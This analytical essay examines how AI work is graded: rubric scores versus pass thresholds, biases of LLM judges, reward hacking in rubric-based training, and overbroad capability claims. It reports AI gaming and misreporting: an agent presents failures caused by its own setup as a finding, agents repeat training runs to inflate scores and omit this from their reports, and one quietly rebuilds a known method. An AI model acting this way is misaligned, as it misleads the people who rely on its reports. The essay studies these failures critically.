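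In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Yet Hong, Burnham and Bye write that every task "would be rejected or revised if a human had submitted it".

The two statements can both be true because the items a model misses can matter more than those it meets. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, a small trial meant to inform a larger study of other models. It set the token budget, the limit on how much text a model may generate, too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own setup had caused them.

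A rubric for that pilot might have ten items, such as choosing suitable models, recording every run, calculating the rates correctly and explaining the results clearly. Astra could meet nine of them and fail only "sets an adequate token budget". It would score 90%, but its report would still mislead whoever planned the main study, and a careless reader would be better off without it. Failing that one item undermines the other nine, because the calculations and the explanation would describe an artefact of the token budget.

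In a different task, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style and asked for a chart. Fable's chart was cluttered with too much information to communicate well, while the one by Epoch's designer was clean and simple. Clutter is hard to capture in a checklist, since each label and data series may be accurate and even useful on its own. Most of the designer's job was deciding what to leave out. Fixing a chart like Fable's may therefore take a larger share of the time than the share of quality it lacks.

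The items also differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. A model that picks up the easy items first can reach 65% quickly and then stay there for a long time. Whoever finishes the work also has to find the 35% that is wrong before fixing it.

However, "rejected or revised" includes both a report that someone has to redo and one that needs a new paragraph. Most employees' first drafts probably need some revision too, so the fairest comparison for the 65% would be the score of an Epoch employee's first draft, which may be well below 100%.

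Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 made an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The removal makes sense if the purpose is to track what AI can't yet do. But it is part of the reason AI failed "every task." Including the chart task would hardly have changed the average, though it would have changed the conclusion that AI can't do any of the work.

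Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models and four others all fell short of the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the organisation's overall measure of AI ability, so even models that led on other tests still could not do these jobs unaided.

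### Partial credit and the pass line

A verdict like November's could follow either almost no improvement since October or a great deal. The usual complaint about acceptance rates is that a strict threshold hides progress until the work is nearly perfect. To see how much it can hide, suppose a task has 20 items, an employer accepts the work only if it meets all of them, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

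| Share of items met | Share of work accepted |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

As a model's accuracy on individual items rises from 65% to 90%, it eliminates more than two-thirds of its mistakes, but the employer still sees almost no usable work. Between 90% and 99%, the acceptance rate rises by 70 percentage points. Someone who tracked only acceptance would miss the early progress and think the improvement was sudden, while someone who tracked only item accuracy would expect usable work much too early.

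Real mistakes cluster in the hard tasks, as they did on Harvey's legal benchmark, rather than occurring independently, so actual acceptance rates are usually higher than these and rise less suddenly. Tasks also differ in how good the work has to be. A single task can go quickly from unusable to automated, as Epoch's basic charts did, while the total across many tasks rises smoothly. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* reports a similar result from MIT research, which found that AI's performance at work is improving broadly and without sudden shocks.

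The Remote Labor Index deals with the complaint by publishing Elo ratings next to its acceptance rates. The ratings are based on graders' judgments of which AI deliverable was closer to being acceptable. Manus had 509 points at launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411, and the professionals' work was fixed at 1,000. Newer models generally did better than older ones, although hardly any of their projects were accepted. The ratings can show progress below the acceptance threshold, but they don't measure how much work remains, because 100 points doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hours or amount of money.

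A grader who rejects a deliverable could estimate how many hours a professional would need to make it acceptable, as METR's reviewers did for code. An employer would learn more from an estimate of 15 minutes for the chart and two days for the pilot experiment than from a percentage of items or a rejection. The estimates would also separate "revised" from "rejected" work. They would be rough, and often too low because people tend to be optimistic about repairs, but graders wouldn't have to decide how many points a token budget is worth.

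Partial credit and a pass threshold suit different purposes. A researcher who wants to know whether models are improving needs the partial scores, but a manager who wants to stop checking the work needs to know how often it passes and how bad the failures are.

### Research reports that claimed success

Epoch's InnovationEval, also from October 2026, tested much harder work and could check the result without relying on anyone's opinion of it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a new technique for training language models. They then compared the improvement with that of a technique human researchers had recently published, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and the two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not been trained on the SDPO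 paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time.

The score is the agent's improvement as a share of the human one:

share of gain = (agent's result − baseline) / (SDPO's result − baseline)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that reached 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain. Sol did best, with 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training time and counted only the parts within the rules, Sol's share fell to 15%. Sol seems to have got that 15% from methods it already had access to. Fable's technique achieved no improvement.

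The agents' own reports gave a different impression. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest. Results vary somewhat by chance, so the best of ten runs of a useless method will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above that method's average. The transcripts show that both agents knew that repeating runs would inflate their scores. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

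The reports also barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the agents' mechanisms, and described those mechanisms in detail even though they did little. Owen and Bye conclude that the reports were not directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. Anna's tax advice had the same kind of gap, but with a smaller effect on the reader. A grader who checked each statement could have passed the reports, and an employer who accepted them would have paid for an innovation that didn't exist.

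Newer models did not solve the task even though their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't say so, although it had searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Carrying out the idea was evidently difficult, as well as having it.

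The 15% needs to be interpreted as carefully as Epoch's 65%. SDPO is a published success, and many research projects produce nothing comparable. If Epoch gave 20 capable researchers the same computing time and the same instruction to invent something new, perhaps most of them would fall short of SDPO too. Because the test compares an agent's attempt with a selected human success, it shows that agents can't reliably match good research, but not how they compare with what a typical researcher produces in a year. It also uses a single paper, and Owen and Bye call their results early. The finding about misleading reports is more solid, because an honest researcher who found nothing would say so.

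A team that includes Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, tried a version in which people judged the research. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese-language reprint of a Nature Portfolio article, describes the method, which the team calls shadow evaluation. The team gave an AI system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers that people had submitted to a leading machine learning conference. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded what the system wrote, giving one piece of work two out of six and the other a score of one out of six.

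The system handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, wrote a credible literature review and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently, so its conclusions narrowed until they meant little. It also left much of its time and computing power unused. Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, it did not game its results, so misleading reports are not inevitable. It lacked research judgement, and Epoch found a similar weakness in its pilot experiment.

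### House style, known authors and small samples

The graders in that study had already done the research themselves, so they knew exactly what they wanted from it. This made them well informed but possibly unfair, since an AI that approached the question differently might have looked wrong to them. Epoch's staff are in a similar position because they have a house style, and another organisation might have published the chart that Epoch found cluttered.

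Judging Fable's work by Epoch's own standards is largely reasonable, because an employee has to meet the employer's requirements, including the peculiar ones, and Epoch gave Fable plenty of examples to learn from. But a model's failure to match Epoch's charts is evidence about its ability to pick up a style from examples, and only weak evidence about its ability to make charts for other people. The verdict on the pilot experiment doesn't depend on style, because no sensible research group would want a setup error as its key finding. Epoch could separate failures of house style from more general failures by asking a few outside researchers to grade the same work by their own standards.

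It is a more serious concern for the Remote Labor Index that graders know which work AI made. The grading screen labels the professional's version as the reference, and the training materials describe common faults of AI work, such as unreadable text in images. Graders who expect those faults will find them more easily, and may also imagine a client who dislikes AI. This could have affected the 45.6% of deliverables with poor quality, which graders had to judge for themselves, but it can't explain an empty file or a video that stops after eight seconds. METR's maintainers, who didn't know who had written the code, also rejected much more AI work than tests did, so graders' prejudice is unlikely to be the main cause of such gaps. As with GDPval, including a second professional's work without telling graders would show how much of the AI's shortfall is due to their bias.

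The main weakness of the Epoch results is the small sample. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, one unlucky run can move a model's average by several points, so a difference of a few points between two models isn't meaningful. The tasks also aren't a random sample of Epoch's work, because Epoch picked them and removed one that AI could do. Even if they were, a model that failed all 11 could still have a true acceptance rate as high as 24%.

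Having few tasks does let graders look much more closely at each one. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* recommends that evaluators publish and analyse the logs of what an agent did, and state how much human help they allowed. In InnovationEval, someone had to read the transcripts for Epoch to learn that the agents knew their repeated runs would inflate the scores, and that reading would have been harder with thousands of tasks. The Remote Labor Index has a broader sample, and each grader spent about 11 minutes on each deliverable. That was enough time to notice that a floor plan didn't match the client's sketch, but a grader would need longer to discover that a well-presented experiment had measured its own token budget.

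## What automated judges reward

Finding a mistake like the one in Epoch's pilot experiment takes an expert hours of reading, so many evaluators have a language model do the grading. This LLM judge is usually an ordinary chat model with special instructions. A program sends it the assignment, one deliverable to score or two to compare, and often a rubric or a reference answer. The judge returns a verdict with a short explanation, and the program records the verdict. HealthBench, FrontierCode and Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval all work this way.

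Automated judging is much cheaper than expert grading. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, paid between about a tenth of a cent and 1.5 cents for each comparison of two chat answers. At those prices, the 1,980 comparisons OpenAI needed for each model on GDPval would cost between $2 and $30, whereas an expert would need roughly a year to make them. Long documents cost more to process, but still far less than an expert charges.

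People complained that automated marking rewards the wrong things long before chat models existed. In 2014 Perelman, a longtime teacher of writing at MIT, and a group of students built a program that strings long words and academic phrases into grammatical nonsense. Commercial essay-marking software gave the results high scores, including 5.4 out of 6 for an essay on privacy. The software scored essays on features that usually accompany good writing but can also appear in nonsense, such as an advanced vocabulary.

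Language models are harder to fool with nonsense, but many of them favour long answers. On AlpacaEval, a popular test in which a judge compares chatbots' answers with those of a fixed model, developers could improve their chatbot's ranking by making its answers longer. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a statistical model of the judge's choices that included the difference in length, then using it to estimate each chatbot's win rate if the two answers had been equally long. The correction raised the ranking's correlation with one based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

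### The same answer in markdown and in prose

Length is one source of *style bias*, a grader's preference for formatting, length, tone or polish when the content is no better. Soumik tested formatting separately. For each of 50 questions, a model wrote the same content once in plain prose and once in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. Five judge models then compared the two versions in both orders, and a fair judge would have called every comparison a tie.

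The first column of scores below is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose markdown. The second column is the share for longer answers minus the share for shorter ones.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
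| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. (Another volunteer picked the first answer all 30 times, and Soumik left those verdicts out.)

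The evidence about people is thin. The two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and with 60 verdicts in all, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 69%. A judge that chooses markdown 97% of the time clearly favours it more than these readers did, but the difference is much less certain for a judge at 73%. The preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always chose markdown for maths questions, but Claude had no overall preference in creative writing. Headings and lists probably help more in a technical answer than in a story.

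Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, and current judges may behave differently. But GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, had the weakest preference for markdown, so newer judges aren't necessarily fairer.

### Length, order, citations and labels

To test length, Soumik used 50 pairs in which a model had tried to expand an answer without adding any facts. The average answer grew from 64 words to 178. Three judges tended to choose the longer version, while Claude chose the shorter one slightly more often. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was missing about 60% of its text. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they can detect when most of an answer is missing, which is much easier than noticing that a page of sound tax advice lacks one deadline.

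Earlier studies found that judges favoured whichever answer came first. Soumik found almost no such effect when judges compared two identical answers, with scores of at most 0.04. But identical answers are an easy case because the judge can call a tie. Soumik also had GPT-4o judge 400 pairs of different answers in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts conflicted. Ties rose from 4% to 21%, so the order changed GPT-4o's verdict on about one pair in six.

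Judges may be less easily swayed when they score one answer at a time. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took good answers to 50 questions and made altered versions, each with a different flaw. GPT-4o gave the clean answers an average of 9.12 out of 10 and the padded ones 8.78. Adding wrong or irrelevant citations reduced the average to 3.94, and a factual error reduced it to 4.00. Gao and colleagues had worried that a confident tone might hide mistakes from the judge, but it usually didn't in this test.

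The size of these drops is doubtful, though. Gao and colleagues write that they kept only altered answers that the same judge had scored at 9 or higher, which is hard to reconcile with averages near 4. Most of the questions were also ones the judge might be able to answer from its training. That training doesn't cover the terms of one client's contract, so the judge has to check the file to tell whether a memo misstates a clause.

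A judge's explanation does not reliably show what influenced its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached false labels to pairs of answers and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better one and explain why. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950, but only 42% when the dates were swapped. Labelling an answer as the work of a human expert also made it more likely to be chosen. Some of the smaller shifts, of three or four verdicts in 100, could be due to chance, but the effect of the dates is too large for that.

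The judges' explanations discussed clarity, fluency and completeness, and none mentioned a label. An evaluator who read them to check for bias would have found nothing wrong.

Judges can also favour text from their own model family, as OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval may have done. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues linked this preference to models' ability to recognise their own writing. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may really be better. In Soumik's comparison of answers by Gemini and Claude, judges did not consistently favour their own family. In the experiment with false labels, both judges preferred text labelled as human to text labelled as AI, so any self-preference probably comes from the writing's style rather than from knowing who wrote it.

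### From chat answers to long documents

Most tests of LLM judges use answers of a few hundred tokens, while a research report can run to many thousands. For *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,966 outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and clinical reviews. They compared experts' verdicts with those of eight judge models, giving some judges a rubric, a reference answer or both.

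The judges matched the experts 56% of the time on average, and the best combination of model and instructions reached 67%. Chen and colleagues put random guessing at about 50%. Their figures count a judge as wrong when it ran out of room for a long document or refused to grade one about criminal law, but those failures would also leave an evaluator without a usable verdict.

Judges were less accurate on longer documents in some collections but not in others, so length alone doesn't explain the low accuracy. One case suggests that judges may also mistake broad coverage for an answer to the question. A user asked how to simulate an electric field acting on a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly software commands and general background, and dealt with the uncertain orientation in a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10,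 while the human score was 5.87.

The order of the documents also mattered much more than it did with identical short answers. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two stories or two clinical reviews, judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 11% to 79% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the type of document. Choosing at random would give inconsistent verdicts on about half the pairs. GPT-5.2 did so on 56% of the pairs of clinical reviews.

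Smaller studies of professional documents are more encouraging. For *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 cases from a test in which AI systems write appeal judgments. The automated judge's scores correlated with theirs at between 0.45, for consistency with the facts, and 0.77, for consistency of the verdict. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a comparison of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another only 58%. Ten pairs is a small sample, but some of what looks like error by a judge must be disagreement among experts.

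An overall correlation can also hide weak agreement on the part that matters most. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), an automated judge's scores for patent drafts had a correlation of 0.717 with a patent attorney's. The two agreed most closely on the quality of the figures, but the correlation was only 0.103 on the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. It may be that low only because the drafts' claims were about equally strong, and only one attorney graded them. Still, someone choosing between two drafts would probably care more about the claims than the figures.

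### Whether judges can recognise depth

Much of a research plan's quality depends on how it handles objections nobody asked the writer to address. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had AI models write plans for research goals taken from published papers. Each goal came with ten rubric items based on its source paper. For each item, a judge also listed which of seven general standards the plan failed to meet, such as having a well-justified rationale or no overlooked flaws.

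GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the plans. Their agreement on whether a plan satisfied an item was moderate, with a kappa between 0.37 and 0.42. Agreement was higher, at about 0.57 to 0.63, on whether the plan covered everything the item asked for, and lower, at below 0.35, on whether its reasoning was justified and whether it had overlooked flaws.

Goel and colleagues also recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare pairs of plans for 100 goals, with three experts for each goal. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of experts 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.44. Gemini's kappa was 0.27 and Claude's was 0.08. The margins of error are around 0.2, so Gemini may be as good a judge as GPT-5-Thinking, but Claude's choices were barely related to the experts'.

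On individual rubric items, the judges were much stricter than the experts. They agreed with only 22% to 49% of the experts' "satisfied" ratings, but with at least 89% of the "unsatisfied" ones. Experts generally accepted an item if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. These figures don't show whether the judges caught real weaknesses that the experts let pass or invented some.

Carrying out the plans would settle the question, but at great expense. A cheaper test is to remove one important safeguard, such as a control group, from a strong plan and check whether the score falls. RubricsTree reports mixed results from a similar test on health advice.

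### RAND's five ways to instruct a judge

Better instructions might make a judge more accurate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five methods:

- *Single rubric:* one prompt contains the whole rubric and the work to grade.
- *Metaprompting:* a model first rewrites the rubric to make it more detailed and structured.
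- *List of items:* the judge answers a separate yes-or-no question for each item on an expert's list.
- *Criteria decomposition:* a model splits a general rubric into smaller, weighted criteria.
- *Prompt optimization:* software adjusts the prompt until it works well on artificial examples.

They applied these methods to four sets of work that experts had already graded: school essays, answers about biology, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and AI responses to harmful requests. The table gives the average difference between GPT-4.1's scores and the experts', as a percentage of the scale.

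| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 43.6% |
| List of items | – | 14.4% | 8.6% | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | – | – | 23.5% |
| Prompt optimization | 20.2% | 12.2% | 18.8% | 46.9% |

The simplest of RAND's methods was the best or nearly the best in every column. Grading item by item helped some weaker judges and cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%, but brought no consistent gain. RubricsTree's yes-or-no criteria did beat another evaluator, but that evaluator had no rubric, while all of RAND's methods started from one. A judge probably benefits from having good criteria and gains much less from considering them one at a time.

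Dev and colleagues also had three administrative assistants grade some of the essays. GPT-4.1's scores were about three percentage points closer to the experts' than the assistants' were, at less than a thousandth of the cost. When three research assistants graded the biology answers, the difference was too small to be sure of. An evaluator with a good rubric therefore has little reason to hire untrained graders. The comparison can't show that an automated judge could replace experts, because the experts' scores were the standard.

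### Training a model on a judge's scores

If two models format their work alike, a judge's taste for markdown hardly affects which one wins. It matters more when a developer uses the judge's scores for training. The model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones with high scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks the score into three parts:

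judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Training raises the score a judge gives, and exploiting the judge's biases is often an easier way to raise it than improving the answers. If a judge gives half a point extra for headings, the model can learn to add headings to everything. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks it by having a stronger judge grade the same answers as training proceeds. A constant gap between the two judges' scores only means that one is more lenient, but a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge's biases.

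Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, three leading models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. In the medical run with the weak judge, all three models rejected 39% of these judgments early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The training judge's most common error was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

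A stronger judge prevented much of the reward hacking but couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. When the three leading models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

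About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on being right or leaving something out, so adding material was the easiest way to score. The same model kept improving on HealthBench, but this is weak evidence that its answers got better, because about three-quarters of HealthBench's weight also rewards inclusion. The experiment's main weakness is that no doctor or scientist compared the trained model's answers with the original's. The three models may share a bias against long answers, though that would not easily explain the fall in factual correctness.

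Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans, using a copy of the original model as the judge. They penalised plans over 750 words and used a stronger judge's scores to decide when to stop. After about 120 steps, the training judge's scores kept rising but the stronger judge's scores began to diverge from them, so they kept the version from step 100. Experts preferred its plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons and gave them an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's.

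The experts still preferred the original model's plans for clarity and feasibility, where the trained model won 44% and 36% of comparisons respectively. The training judge was poor at penalising unnecessary cost and effort, and the trained model's plans became more complicated. Training on a judge's scores can evidently produce real improvement, but it can also make the work worse in ways the judge's scores don't reflect.

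### Experts like polish too

Human experts share some of these preferences. In *Style over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, expert annotators and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Length also seemed to sway the lawyers in JUDGMENTBENCH. Goel and colleagues' experts may also have been impressed by plans that merely looked more thorough, since nobody carried the plans out.

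Agreement with people is therefore an imperfect test of whether a remedy works. Soumik had judges reason step by step and score five criteria, with the answers shown in both orders, before a verdict counted. Claude's agreement with human preferences rose from 58% to 69.5%, but its preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced that preference to 0.49, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Removing the formatting before judging would be more thorough and is fine for chat answers, but the layout of a slide deck is part of the work, so evaluators should score it separately.

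Reference answers help automated judges most when there is one right result. In tests by Chen and colleagues, reference answers raised judges' accuracy from 55% to 82% at checking whether a long analysis had reached the correct answer. Accuracy stayed at about 50% on clinical reviews, which experts had judged for insight. Rubrics raised accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports, but made no difference or slightly lowered it on the clinical reviews.

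Mixed panels of judges help less than one might expect. When Goel and colleagues combined their three judges by majority vote, the kappa with the experts was 0.30, lower than GPT-5-Thinking's 0.44 alone, though the margins of error overlap. A panel does make it easier to check for self-preference. GPT-5-Thinking was both a judge and the writer of the highest-scoring plans, and its plans still scored highest when Goel and colleagues counted only the other two judges' scores. But a panel of Soumik's five judges would still have favoured markdown.

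Expert spot checks can correct for a judge's errors without requiring experts to read everything. Suppose a judge accepts 800 of 1,000 memos. Lawyers read a random 50 of the accepted memos and reject ten, then read 50 of the rejected ones and accept five. The best estimate of the number of acceptable memos is

800 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.1 = 660

The acceptance rate is therefore about 66% rather than 80%. With so few checks, it could plausibly be from 57% to 75%, but the lawyers needed to read only a tenth of the memos. The correction depends on the accuracy of their verdicts, so they shouldn't know what the automated judge decided, and they need enough time to notice what a memo leaves out.

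## From graded work to claims about what AI can do

Expert spot checks can correct an acceptance rate for a particular set of memos, but readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether AI can do a lawyer's work. A *capability claim* is a public statement about what an AI system can do, inferred from evaluation results. The inference can fail even if every grade is right, because the claim may cover tasks, readers or standards that the test didn't.

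### Human parity, one sentence at a time

In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its translation system had matched human performance on Chinese news. Hassan and colleagues presented the evidence in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with an English translation and rated, from 0 to 100, how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The best version of the system scored about the same as professional translations that Microsoft had commissioned. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores, so the system met their definition.

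Translation researchers have long separated two qualities that this test combined in one rating. They use *adequacy* to mean how much of the original meaning a translation preserves, which is closer to correctness than to fitness for purpose. *Fluency* is how well the translation reads in the new language. Evaluations funded by the US defence department in the early 1990s already scored the two separately, because either can fail without the other. "The bank approved the loan" is fluent English, but it mistranslates a sentence saying that the bank refused the loan. Microsoft's raters answered a question about adequacy, but had no separate question about fluency.

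Läubli, Sennrich and Volk re-tested the claim later that year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators to choose between human translations and Microsoft's own machine output, shown either one sentence or one whole article at a time. Translators judging adequacy saw the Chinese source, while those judging fluency saw only the English.

| Quality judged | Text shown | Machine preferred | Tie | Human preferred |
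|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy | Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The first row is consistent with Microsoft's result. The machine's lead there is small enough to be chance, so professionals who judged the meaning of isolated sentences had no clear preference. When they read whole articles, they preferred the human translations. The system translated each sentence separately, and in one article it translated the name of one service, "WeChat Move the Car", three different ways. Each version might pass on its own, but someone reading the article could think it was about three services.

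Reading whole articles was only part of what changed the verdict. Professionals preferred the human version's fluency even in single sentences, so a separate question about fluency would have counted against parity even without longer texts. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral and colleagues found that part of the Chinese in the test had itself been translated from English. When they looked only at text first written in Chinese, the machine translations no longer matched the human ones. They also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from machine translations.

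The comparisons came from a small number of translators, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They are also dated, since current models routinely translate whole documents. But Microsoft's system was the same in both tests. Hassan and colleagues had good evidence that bilingual crowd workers rated its sentences as highly as a professional's, and they cautioned that the result might not extend to other languages or kinds of text. Their claim of "human parity" was too broad mainly because people read whole news articles rather than isolated sentences.

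### Twelve accountants and four tasks

Claims that AI beats professionals are now often based on finished work rather than sentences. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, subtitled "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants" (Barton, 2026), reports a test by Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents. Twelve accountants completed four month-end closes, in which a company settles its books for the month. For each close, they had to search the company's working files for the right numbers, do the calculations and hand in a table of results.

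The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

The finding is solid for these four closes. If the model's true chance of a perfect score were below about 86%, it would get 20 perfect scores in a row less than 5% of the time. But repeating four tasks doesn't make them a better sample of accounting. If Mercor had included a fifth close that the model always got wrong, the average would have dropped to 80%. The 20 perfect attempts don't show how common such tasks are.

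A score of 37% is low for the 12 participants, who were all licensed and had an average of about five and a half years' experience, a lot for people described as junior. Employers would have noticed if accountants like these got nearly two-thirds of every month-end close wrong. Mercor's tasks derive from a benchmark designed to stump AI models, so they contain realistic but hard-to-spot requirements that build on one another. Suppose a results table has ten figures and the accountant overlooks an unpaid invoice. The score is 90% if the invoice affects only the last figure but could be zero if it affects all ten, even though the mistake is the same and a reviewer could correct it just as quickly.

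The participants did about as well as the task writers had predicted, which was 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for one at mid-level. Mercor had also left them without coworkers who could answer questions and without the knowledge of a client that an accountant builds up over months. Barton acknowledges both points and writes that the results do not mean accountants are replaceable. Mercor considered not publishing the results because people might misread them.

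The model's result is still not trivial. Someone who needs a correct table of month-end figures would rather have the model's, and in this kind of work correctness is most of what makes an answer adequate. The claim in the body of the article that leading models beat these accountants on "medium-length, well-defined accounting tasks" is well supported for tasks similar to the four. But the subtitle leaves out that qualification, and many people will read only the subtitle.

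Mercor's cost comparison also depends on the scoring. In it, each criterion met cost $0.21 for the model and $10.35 for the accountants, a 49-fold difference. Because the accountants met only about 37% of the criteria, their cost per criterion *attempted* was closer to $3.80, or 18 times the model's. The rest of the difference comes from their low scores. Neither figure includes the cost of checking the model's table, which an employer would surely want done before relying on it.

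Mercor planned to measure how much AI helps accountants but dropped the idea because the model alone had already reached the maximum. The study therefore can't show what an accountant would add to the model's work, or whether accountants who use AI would catch its mistakes on harder closes.

### A best score of 12%

A month after Mercor's result, the research firm SemiAnalysis released *GDPx*, a benchmark that tests what AI agents can do in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). It has 206 tasks, which 14 specialised companies helped to build, according to the benchmark's website (SemiAnalysis, *GDPx*). Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks.

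Opus 5.5 is newer than the model that scored 100% on Mercor's closes, so the difference can't mean that AI got worse at financial work.

| | Mercor's accounting test | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Four simplified, well-defined month-end closes | 206 tasks in 11 fields, built to be very hard |
| Scoring | Share of criteria met | All-or-nothing by default in finance and law |
| Best result | 100% | 12.0% at launch |
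| Human score | About 37% | No figure beside the launch scores |
| Author's business | Recruits experts who make data for AI developers | Sells research, and built the test with data companies |

The tasks explain much of the difference. Mercor simplified its tasks so that one person could finish them, while SemiAnalysis wanted tasks that current models would usually fail. Kan and colleagues discuss the expertise needed to build a finance task that leading models can solve less than 20% of the time. Low scores on such a test partly reflect the deliberate choice of hard tasks. They show that AI can't yet do some work reliably, but not how much of a banker's week that work takes up.

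The choice of fields also limits what the 12% can mean. Kan and colleagues think that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where a very capable model is worth its price, so they left out government, real estate and insurance. This is sensible for investors who want to know which model is ahead at the hardest work. But it would be wrong to conclude that AI can do 12% of valuable work, because the tasks weren't sampled from the whole economy or weighted to represent it.

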